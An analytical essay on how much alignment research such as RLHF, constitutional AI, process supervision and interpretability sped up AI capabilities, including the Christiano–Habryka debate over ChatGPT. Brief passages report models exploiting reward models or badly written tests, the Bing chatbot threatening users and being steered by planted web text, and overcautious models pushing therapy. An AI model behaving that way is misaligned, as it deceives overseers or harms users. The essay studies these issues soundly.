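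The improvements in safety were uneven too. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request it was no better, and when a prompt asked for toxic text it was much worse. It also showed no improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues say the model's greatest limitation is perhaps that it usually follows instructions even when doing so could cause harm. They had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

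InstructGPT was therefore aligned mainly in the sense that it did what its user asked, which is a real kind of alignment and also what customers pay for.

This training took little computing power compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest model used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for its supervised stage and 60 for its reinforcement learning stage, while pretraining GPT-3 used 3,640. (A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second.) The two stages together used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining. These figures cover only computing, not the contractors' wages.

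The reinforcement learning stage used about 5 × 10^21 operations in total, and GPT-3's pretraining used about 3 × 10^23. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations. GPT-3's pretraining would have needed approval, but the reinforcement learning run that made the model much more useful would not have, if inspectors had counted it separately.

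### New ability or better use of old ability

In the comparison between the 1.3-billion-parameter model and GPT-3, raters judged which answer better served a customer's request, and GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task at all. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with a list of further story assignments, whereas the large InstructGPT began telling the story. A much smaller model can win comparisons like that by following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it knew more or reasoned better. RLHF did roughly as much for customer satisfaction as a hundredfold increase in model size, but far less for general ability.

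The second row of the table is a light version of the fairer test, in which the original model gets plenty of help. A helpful prompt cut InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 from a reward gap of 1.7 to 0.9, so prompting alone recovered about half of it. OpenAI hadn't tried especially hard to find that prompt. Two of the researchers held a competition, each spending an hour looking for good ones. A separate prompt for each kind of task might well have recovered more. Ouyang and colleagues also note that GPT-3 could already answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, but needed more careful prompting.

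*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a better test, run at Anthropic. The researchers wanted "techniques to train AI agents that are helpful, honest, and harmless", and collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, contractors tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of two replies. The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and gave them standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language.

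The effect of RLHF depended on model size. Models below about 10 billion parameters did worse across a wide range of tests after the training. The two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better than the originals on every test except a trivia quiz when the prompt contained no worked examples. When the prompt did include examples, the large RLHF models did about as well as the originals. One would expect this if RLHF had mostly taught the models to understand what a question was asking for, because the examples would have shown the original models the same thing.

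The results on programming are similar. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models that had already trained on Python code. The feedback contained almost no code, yet the largest model became better at writing short programs. It still outperformed the original model when each had up to 100 attempts at a problem, so it might have been able to solve problems the original could not. But the gains were modest, and putting a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF. When the prompt contained faulty code, RLHF gave no advantage.

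Bai and colleagues asked whether the training gave the model new abilities, a question they called "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". During most of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of how far the model had drifted from its starting point. They showed that this pattern is expected when a model has changed only slightly, and suggested that it might mark the stage at which training merely favours some of the model's existing behaviours over others. This conjecture is weaker evidence than the tests with examples in the prompt, but it supports the same conclusion.

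RLHF can produce new abilities in other settings. The simulated robot in the 2017 experiments couldn't do a backflip before training, and no prompt would have changed that. It learned through extensive practice, with human comparisons used to define the goal. The language models of 2022 had already learned most of what they knew in pretraining, and RLHF was a short final stage. It mainly improved how they used their existing ability, and the improvement was large for so little additional training. There is little evidence that it gave these models new general ability.

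There are reasons to doubt the pattern with size. Nearly all of Anthropic's comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was scoring small models on answers unlike those it had been trained on, which Bai and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the small models' losses. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model also initially got worse on HellaSwag, a test on which Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model improved, so the results don't fit a simple rule about size. Differences in the two companies' training data or test formats could explain the disagreement. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the pattern some support, because it found that the benefits of milder alignment measures also grew with size and that these measures did not harm large models.

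Even a rough dependence on model size would matter to inspectors, because a laboratory could honestly report that its safety method had made a small test model less capable, and the same method might make a frontier model more capable. This is why Bai and colleagues warned other researchers against drawing conclusions from small models. An inspector would need results from a model close in size to the one the laboratory intended to train.

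Bai and colleagues also found evidence for an objection to the idea of a negative alignment tax, namely that only the helpfulness part of RLHF improves performance. Raters judging only helpfulness preferred models trained only for helpfulness, but those models were also much easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Some early versions with too much harmlessness training told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was smaller in larger reward models, but Bai and colleagues still expected caution to reduce performance somewhat.

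### Human feedback in frontier training since 2025

These findings come from models that are now several generations old. OpenAI used the same general method for ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, and training on human preferences became a normal part of making a chatbot. But the advances in mathematics and programming that have most impressed observers since late 2024 owe much more to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This training scores the model with a test that has a definite result, such as whether a program runs correctly or a final answer matches the known one. Developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems this way without anyone having to compare its answers. There is also no reward model of human preferences to exploit, although the model can still learn to pass a badly written test without solving the problem.

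The Chinese company DeepSeek described this division of labour when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It trained R1's reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers, and later used reward models based on preferences to make the model more helpful and less harmful. In 2026, human feedback is still used wherever no automatic check exists, as with the tone of a reply, the quality of an essay or the decision to refuse a request, though AI systems now make many of the judgements that contractors used to make. The leading companies don't publish enough about their latest models for outsiders to tell how much of the training relies on each kind of feedback.

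A government that fears an intelligence recursion should probably worry more about training on checkable tasks than about RLHF. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, and a computer can score a good part of that work. Practice on such tasks can also extend what a model can do, and in this it resembles the backflip training more than InstructGPT's short final stage. Both methods use reinforcement learning, but that does not justify counting all the progress of the past two years as spillover from RLHF.

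It is still plausible that safety work contributed to today's capabilities through practical experience. In 2022, Bai and colleagues wrote that they did "not have much experience applying RL techniques to large generative models", and reported that training was sometimes unstable. Their alignment project built the software for running reinforcement learning on large language models and taught its staff which settings worked. Some of that probably helped when the laboratories later turned to mathematics and code. But PPO was a general-purpose algorithm that researchers already used for games and robots, and companies had strong commercial reasons to try it on language models eventually. Benchmark scores from 2022 can't show how many months the practical experience saved.

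## How much of ChatGPT's success human feedback caused

People who blame alignment research for the AI race usually point to ChatGPT. They argue that human feedback (RLHF) made the chatbot good, its quality drew users, the users drew money and rivals, and the money sped up AI. The dates fit the later steps fairly well. The earlier steps are harder to judge, because OpenAI changed several things at once when it released ChatGPT, and because other companies might have developed RLHF anyway.

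### From the launch to the race

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The company had trained it in much the same way as InstructGPT, but started from a model in its newer GPT-3.5 series. Five days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it had passed a million users. Reuters reported that the bank UBS estimated it had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and that the bank's analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from September 2026, reports 1.2 billion weekly users.

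Rivals and investors responded to ChatGPT within weeks. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over it. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing, the next day.

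Google's response fits the story well, since the company already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, and had kept it out of general release. Microsoft's investment fits less well, because Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, that the two companies were in advanced talks about more. ChatGPT may still have hastened the deal or made it bigger.

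### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

Paul Christiano was the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano (2023) defended that work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI.

He argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought that by then companies would have adopted it for their own reasons. He also thought that safety researchers generally do little to speed up AI, since they are a small share of the field and aren't trying to.

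He weighed several benefits against this small downside. Researchers could not learn how human oversight fails until someone had built a basic version of it. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, use the same techniques. He added that holding RLHF back would have left people underestimating AI for longer, and they would then have caught up more abruptly, with less time to study powerful systems.

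Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the forum's comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. His figure covers extra spending across the industry, much of it inside Google, and is unrelated to the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly invested. ChatGPT's success also counted against an argument he recalled hearing from researchers for two years, that RLHF could not be an important commercial bottleneck because people focused on capabilities would already have been working on it.

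Habryka's opening claim that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3 was too strong. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved significantly since then. A fair test would compare two models that are much closer together.

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI sold such a pair, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, using PPO and a reward model, as in InstructGPT. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested "real but modest" differences between the two, and concluded that a chatbot trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect on the public.

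Another commenter had the opposite impression. They had run small Turing tests with text-davinci-002 and found its conversation unimpressive, but when they tried ChatGPT on its first day, they quickly thought it was much better. They admitted that the older model might have needed better prompts.

Even a careful comparison of these models would not measure what human feedback contributed. Another commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* explained that text-davinci-002 seems to have been trained on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. People's judgements therefore shaped both models, and comparing them mainly tests whether reinforcement learning adds much to copying the best-rated answers. If alignment researchers had never promoted human feedback, text-davinci-002 might have been worse too.

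The comparison has other problems. OpenAI warned that models trained by the same method might have used different data, so the newer model's advantage could come partly from better pretraining or an unrelated technique. These differences could make RLHF look more or less useful than it was.

OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment controlled for these differences better. Its raters preferred the full model to one trained only on supervised examples 73% of the time, which is a bigger gap than "nearly as well" suggests, although the supervised model also took less human labour to make. Imitation could probably have produced a usable chatbot in 2022, but a noticeably worse one.

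### Bing and the cost of bad behaviour

Average benchmark scores can also miss what matters most to a company with a reputation to protect. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, pointed out in the same discussion that accuracy on ordinary test questions reveals little about how a chatbot behaves with hostile users. Two models might differ by only a few points on a benchmark even though only one is fit to release.

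The new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, looked like a test of this. Soon after its launch in February 2023, it insulted and threatened some users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that the next best method after RLHF gave an "economically unviable" product, and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

This evidence depends on a guess about Microsoft's training. One commenter accepted the guess but thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, but text-davinci-002 and the early-2022 version of LaMDA did not, even though neither used RLHF. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation, though he was sceptical enough to suggest a bet. Bing could also search the web, and some users put text online to steer it, which people could not do to ChatGPT at the time.

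Microsoft left the chatbot available but within days limited conversations to five exchanges, which kept most users from seeing the worst behaviour while engineers worked on the model. The episode shows that a badly trained chatbot can embarrass a large company, but not that a well-made supervised one would have failed.

### A free chat window

Christiano had another explanation for ChatGPT's popularity. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with ordinary people, it was easy to try, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Another commenter thought a convenient, free interface explained most of the excitement, and guessed that a chatbot built with imitation learning and clever prompts would have impressed journalists and investors about as much.

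Following instructions well was apparently not enough to make a model a popular craze. The best evidence is that, before ChatGPT, OpenAI had been selling instruction-following models since January 2022 through its application programming interface (API), which lets developers use a model in their own software. Anyone who opened an account could also try the models on a web page called the Playground. They found customers but did not become a craze.

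Anthropic's experience also suggests that human feedback alone doesn't explain ChatGPT's success. Bai and colleagues described the company's RLHF-trained assistant in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, but Anthropic kept it mostly for research, and it had no comparable effect on the market.

A free chat window might not have been enough by itself. Meta opened a free chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to the American public in August 2022, and few people remember it. It had no reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its underlying model was also weaker than GPT-3.5, so its failure doesn't settle whether human feedback made the difference. Christiano blamed weak underlying models for the failure of earlier chatbots, while Habryka thought their biggest problem had been a tendency to say controversial things.

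Training and packaging probably also depended on each other. Giving millions of strangers free access to a model is less risky for a company if the model usually declines to say something appalling. Human feedback may have contributed more by making OpenAI willing to release the chatbot so widely than by improving its answers. None of the comparisons from 2022 can separate these effects, because OpenAI introduced the free chat window and the new training at almost the same time.

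### What the money was worth in time

Habryka and Christiano began far apart on the value of ChatGPT. They came much closer once they explained what their numbers meant.

Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion and that such totals vary by about 50% with market conditions and product success. He attributed half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to products. His $10 billion figure for ChatGPT was therefore 8–20% of that amount. He raised his figure for ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing the UBS estimate of 100 million users.

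Christiano objected that this reasoning gives too many things credit for the same money. OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the GPT-3 release and Google's decisions all contributed, and their shares can't add up to more than the whole. He preferred to ask how much investment was brought forward, and by how long. But he was happy to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%, and he estimated that this would bring artificial general intelligence forward by a week or two.

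Habryka thought the new money would do more than that, because much of it would go directly to general AI rather than to routine applications. He multiplied its effect by three to five and allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race dramatically.

| Whose estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
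| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least 4–8 weeks. Both men were guessing. One commenter thought that $200–500 billion was far too high and that the major companies would together spend closer to $50 billion. With a lower total, the same $10 billion would have a larger effect.

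The two also worried about different things. Habryka didn't want Google and Microsoft to race each other, because he considered them less careful than the existing AI laboratories and expected regulation to become harder. An estimate in weeks doesn't measure those effects. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors, so regulation could become easier or harder.

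### How soon others would have built it

Christiano was confident that the industry would have developed RLHF without the safety researchers. He believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, and Christiano thought he would have turned to language models after GPT-3's success and done "this or something else equally good".

Habryka did not find this convincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it removed a commercial bottleneck. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, he knew of no other laboratory that had built an RLHF system before ChatGPT.

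DeepMind also described a chatbot trained with human feedback, Sparrow, in September 2022. But one of Sparrow's senior researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on fine-tuning language models with human feedback before he moved to DeepMind. Sparrow is therefore a weak counterexample to Habryka's point. Every well-known RLHF project for chatbots before December 2022 seems to have involved people from the same small circle.

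But other groups were close to a substitute. The FLAN and T0 collections had already shown that researchers outside OpenAI wanted models to follow instructions. The appeal of human feedback was also obvious to outsiders once OpenAI published its results. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post written soon afterwards, predicted that the method would be a big deal and that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested". From early 2022, any well-funded company had a published method and a reason to use it. This shows how quickly others could have copied the method, but we can't infer from it how long they would have needed to invent it.

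### An illustrative range in months

The table below multiplies two invented numbers to illustrate how much RLHF may have sped up AI progress through ChatGPT. The delay is how many months later the chatbot boom would have begun if safety researchers had never worked on RLHF. The slowdown is how much more slowly AI would have advanced during those months without the boom's money and competition.

| Case | Delay | Slowdown | Acceleration |
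|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 month | 10% | 0.1 months, or about 3 days |
| Middle | 4 months | 15% | 0.6 months, or about 18 days |
| High | 12 months | 25% | 3 months |

The low case assumes that Christiano is right about imitation. OpenAI would then have trained a chatbot on good example conversations, released it free a little later than it released ChatGPT, and got much the same public response. The low case also assumes that the new money had little immediate effect, because companies need time to hire people and build data centres.

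In the middle case, the public doesn't notice how good language models have become until about March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Christiano thought that release would probably have closed the gap between what the models could do and what people believed they could do.

The high case assumes Habryka is right about Bing. In this case, chatbots without RLHF keep embarrassing their makers, so companies hold back for a year until somebody develops human feedback for commercial reasons. The high case also assumes that the boom quickly leads to faster research.

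ChatGPT's enormous growth since 2023 has a limited effect on this estimate, because the acceleration can't exceed the delay. This ceiling assumes that without ChatGPT, the boom would have come later but followed a similar course. If it had been more abrupt, as Christiano expected, the true acceleration would be smaller. If a different company had led it and set off a milder race, ChatGPT's effect could be larger and more lasting than the formula allows.

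A few weeks seems the most reasonable guess on this evidence, though three months is not absurd. The estimate covers only the effect through ChatGPT, so it leaves out whatever laboratories gained from their early practice with reinforcement learning on language models. It also doesn't measure how far one country moved ahead of another, and the Chinese company Baidu presented a chatbot, Ernie Bot, as early as March 2023.

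### "It would have happened anyway"

One commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected to Christiano's defence. The commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference for good or ill, and if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for the capability gains. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and differently matters a great deal in science, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

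That is a fair answer, but it applies to the costs as well. A head start that gave safety researchers more time to study RLHF could also give companies more time to sell it. Christiano's position is strongest if most of the head start fell in years when the method had little commercial value, and he did say that his team was working on it "before it was a big deal commercially". That describes 2017 to 2020 well, but it is less true of 2022, when OpenAI was already selling models from this line of work. Some members of Christiano's team had begun applying the research to products before then.

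The defence that companies would soon have built RLHF for profit would both reassure and worry a foreign government. If it is true, the alignment researchers deserve little blame for the race, and a rival that had sabotaged their work would have gained very little time. But it also means that RLHF was worth building for profit, so a company with no interest in safety could have run much the same programme, with the same contractors and training runs. A rival watching from outside in 2021 would have had no good way to tell the two programmes apart.

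## Other safety methods: which spilled over and which did not

RLHF is only one case. To learn how often alignment research advances capabilities, an analyst needs a list of safety methods compiled for some other purpose.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, provide a useful starting list of seven representative safety methods. They chose the methods to study whether they would fail in the same circumstances, without regard to spillover. Five are RLHF, feedback from AI systems, debate between AI systems, weak-to-strong generalization (training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements) and representation engineering. The other two, iterated distillation and amplification and a design called Scientist AI, are still largely proposals.

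The count at the end of this section covers the five methods that researchers have tried on language models and six kinds of work that Dung and Mai left off their list: process supervision, research on induction heads, removal of hazardous knowledge, refusal training, deliberately misaligned test models and dangerous-capability evaluations.

### Feedback from AI systems

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced some of the human judges in RLHF with a language model. They expected that people would need AI help to supervise AI systems as those systems matched or overtook humans at more and more tasks. They also wanted an assistant that explained its refusals instead of dodging the question, and training goals that anyone could read. Another motive was to save time by changing the model's objective without collecting new human labels, which a product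 team would want too.

The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful. Researchers give it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and it usually complies. They then tell it to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a short list, the "constitution", and to rewrite the answer. In the wifi example, the new version calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it. After several rounds, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the final rewrites.

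Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A language model receives both answers and one of the principles as a multiple-choice question, and picks the better answer. These choices train a preference model, and the rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF.

RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. Bai and colleagues replaced the labels for harmfulness with about ten principles and a few worked examples, though they kept human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. The method mainly saved labour, and the experiments give little reason to think that it made the model more capable in general.

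Google researchers later compared AI feedback with human feedback for training models to summarise. People preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to a supervised model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback model. AI feedback was cheaper and worked about as well.

Companies soon used AI feedback for purposes that had little to do with harm. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, the company used constitutional AI, which greatly improved results on subjective evaluations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness reward model used for the reasoning model R1 and trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, making at least 264,000 judgements. At an illustrative rate of one a minute, people would have needed 4,400 hours to make that many.

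DeepSeek used this reward model, together with more training on reasoning problems, in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning. The model's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, but its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. As with RLHF, the model mostly improved at serving its users. The ArenaHard score may overstate that improvement, because V3 had judged the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format.

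The causal link is strong, since a Chinese competitor cited Anthropic's safety method as its source. But Anthropic's head start on the broader idea may have been short. The same month that Anthropic published its method, university researchers with no particular safety motive published Self-Instruct, in which GPT-3 wrote examples for its own fine-tuning. Once language models could follow instructions, it was fairly obvious that they could do some of the labelling.

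### Process supervision

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while the usual alternative, outcome supervision, rewards it only for reaching the right final answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) gave a safety reason for preferring process supervision, saying that it trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". A model rewarded only for its answers might reach them in a way nobody would approve of, and its reasoning would be harder for people to check.

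The full paper is *Let's Verify Step by Step*. OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems and trained a process reward model to predict whether each step was correct. The score for a whole solution is the probability that all of its steps are right:

Score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the reward model gives each step of a hypothetical ten-step solution a 98% chance of being correct, the score is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If it gives one step only a 30% chance, the score drops to 0.25, even if the final answer is right.

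OpenAI tested this on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. A language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose one. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes. The most common answer was correct for 69.6%. The two reward models had different training data, so this comparison wasn't quite fair, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that controlled for the difference.

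OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". The experiment supports only half of that claim, because it showed better mathematics but did not test whether the method made any model safer. The researchers used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment could not show whether people would find that model's reasoning easier to trust.

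An earlier DeepMind study strengthens the case that process supervision improves safety and weakens the case that it improves capability. On primary-school word problems, models trained with feedback only on final answers (outcome supervision) got about as many answers right as models trained with feedback on each step (process supervision), and they needed fewer labels. Feedback on the steps mainly reduced faulty reasoning behind correct answers.

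### Did it lead to reasoning models?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. *The case for a negative alignment tax* calls o1 the strongest evidence so far that process supervision, which rewards each step of reasoning, improves both capabilities and alignment. But the essay doesn't show that OpenAI trained o1 this way, and OpenAI has not published the details. The company has attributed its reasoning models' progress to large-scale reinforcement learning. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, for example, says that o3 improved as OpenAI put more computing power into this training. Such training could reward steps, outcomes or both.

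The evidence of a link through people is better. Hunter Lightman, the lead author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, belonged to an OpenAI team called MathGen, and TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* (2025) reports that people consider the team instrumental to the company's reasoning models. A member of the OpenAI group that prepared a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad told Scientific American that he was also on MathGen. But the team may have changed its methods while keeping its staff. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, told Sequoia Capital that it took years of research and that much of this research "didn't actually pan out".

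MathGen's history also makes it harder to call process supervision a safety method at all. Lightman told TechCrunch that the team was trying to make models better at mathematical reasoning, which is a capability goal. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, co-wrote the process supervision paper with him, so the safety argument was probably sincere, but some of the work might well have gone ahead without it.

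DeepSeek's results are the best test of whether reasoning models needed process supervision. Its researchers trained a model called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it only for a correct result and for following a set format. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

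If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0 (ignoring the format reward), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely. Every step in a correct answer gets the same credit, even a bad step that the model later corrected, which is the weakness process supervision was meant to fix.

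A crude training signal was enough to raise R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it further, to 86.7%. The model also began to go back and check its own work without being taught to.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models too, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists them under "Unsuccessful Attempts". The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether a step was right, because automatic labels were unreliable and human ones too slow to collect. A model in training also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers did find process reward models good at choosing among finished answers, which is how OpenAI had used them in 2023. They caution that their failure doesn't mean the approach can't work.

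Inexperience doesn't explain the failure. Peiyi Wang led Math-Shepherd, a 2023 project that labelled each step of a solution automatically by testing how often continuing from there led to the right answer. Chinese researchers had therefore picked up OpenAI's idea within months and made it cheaper. Wang was later one of the two researchers whom DeepSeek credits with showing that a simpler method, rewarding outcomes, leads to long chains of reasoning.

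R1's base model could still have picked up reasoning habits from OpenAI's models, because it had trained on web pages that contained many of their answers. To check, DeepSeek applied outcome rewards to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on a competition test, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's makers had tuned to follow instructions, so outcome rewards evidently worked without examples from o1.

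DeepSeek's evidence shows that a laboratory could build a strong reasoning model without process supervision by January 2025, but it can't show what OpenAI did. If process supervision helped OpenAI finish o1 sooner, it may also have sped up the companies that rushed to match o1, though nobody has published evidence for this.

Research on process supervision has continued, now mostly to improve reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, a project led by the Chinese company Tencent, use it to give a model credit for the correct steps before its first mistake. They say that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on outcomes and that scores for steps are often noisy. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that guiding a search step by step with a process reward model took more computation than choosing among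 complete solutions and did no better.

Other researchers are trying to make the labels more reliable. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes using labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes fixed checks on each step instead of a learned judge, on the grounds that a model can game the judge.

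The original safety aim, reasoning that people can follow, has had less commercial success. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language when it trained R1. The reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance, an alignment tax small enough that DeepSeek accepted it.

### Interpretability and new architectures

Induction heads are the usual example of interpretability research making models more capable, which would seem an unlikely result of studying the computation inside a model. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic researchers found these small components, which continue repeated patterns, in language models. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier mention and makes "Potter" more likely. The researchers argued that induction heads might account for much of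 a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. They hoped understanding models in this detail would help people make them safe.

When Stanford researchers and their colleagues published *Hungry Hungry Hippos* in December 2022, almost all language models were transformers. Transformers compare every word with every earlier word, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of what they have read, but they were worse at language. The researchers tested state-space models on small artificial tasks, one of them based on induction heads, and found that they were bad at recalling particular earlier words and at comparing words across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to fix both faults.

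H3 came within 0.4 points of a transformer on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A hybrid that kept two of the transformer's attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 point, and larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers. Some of the same researchers followed H3 with Hyena in February 2023, again using small tasks inspired by interpretability research to guide the design. Hyena matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

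H3 and Hyena did not replace the transformer, but a related design, Mamba, has done better commercially. Tri Dao, one of H3's inventors, developed Mamba with Albert Gu in 2023, and they also gave it an induction-head test. AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention, including several from Nvidia in 2025.

The interpretability work gave these designers a test that took little compute and exposed a weakness before they began a full training run. This helped, but probably only a little. Researchers had used similar recall tests on neural networks since at least 2014, and were already well into the search for an alternative to attention that needed less compute. The designers would probably have found the same weakness another way, perhaps a few months later.

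The episode still worried some safety researchers. In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked in a forum essay, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, whether such findings might advance capabilities faster than alignment. They thought the answer varied too much between projects for a general rule, but recommended publishing most work widely and sharing the work most likely to help capabilities with only a small trusted group at first. That same month, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that researchers should keep their work private if they came to understand AI systems well enough to advance the frontier.

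Open publication greatly benefits a young field, because outsiders find mistakes and newcomers learn the methods. It also lets foreign governments see what the researchers are doing. If interpretability researchers followed Soares's advice, rival states could not examine their most powerful results.

Interpretability methods that alter a model's behaviour have had less influence on products. Representation engineering raised scores on TruthfulQA, but it has no well-known use in making commercial models more capable. A related technique breaks a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts, but Dung and Mai write that it still faces significant problems of scale and evaluation.

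### Debate and weak supervisors

Debate is one of the safety methods meant for a time when AI systems know more than the people checking them. In a 2024 experiment, judges answered questions about stories they had not read. Hearing two AI systems argue for opposing answers raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%. Debate helps the judge use knowledge that the debaters already have. Companies have not reported using it to make a product more capable.

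Research on weak-to-strong generalization tests whether a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor without copying its mistakes. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2023 that GPT-4, trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's level, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, from 2024, describes a similar idea for mathematics, in which a process reward model trained on easier problems scores solutions to harder ones. The paper calls this "scalable alignment" but presents it as a way to keep improving AI systems beyond human ability, so spillover into capabilities would be part of the purpose if the method worked at the frontier.

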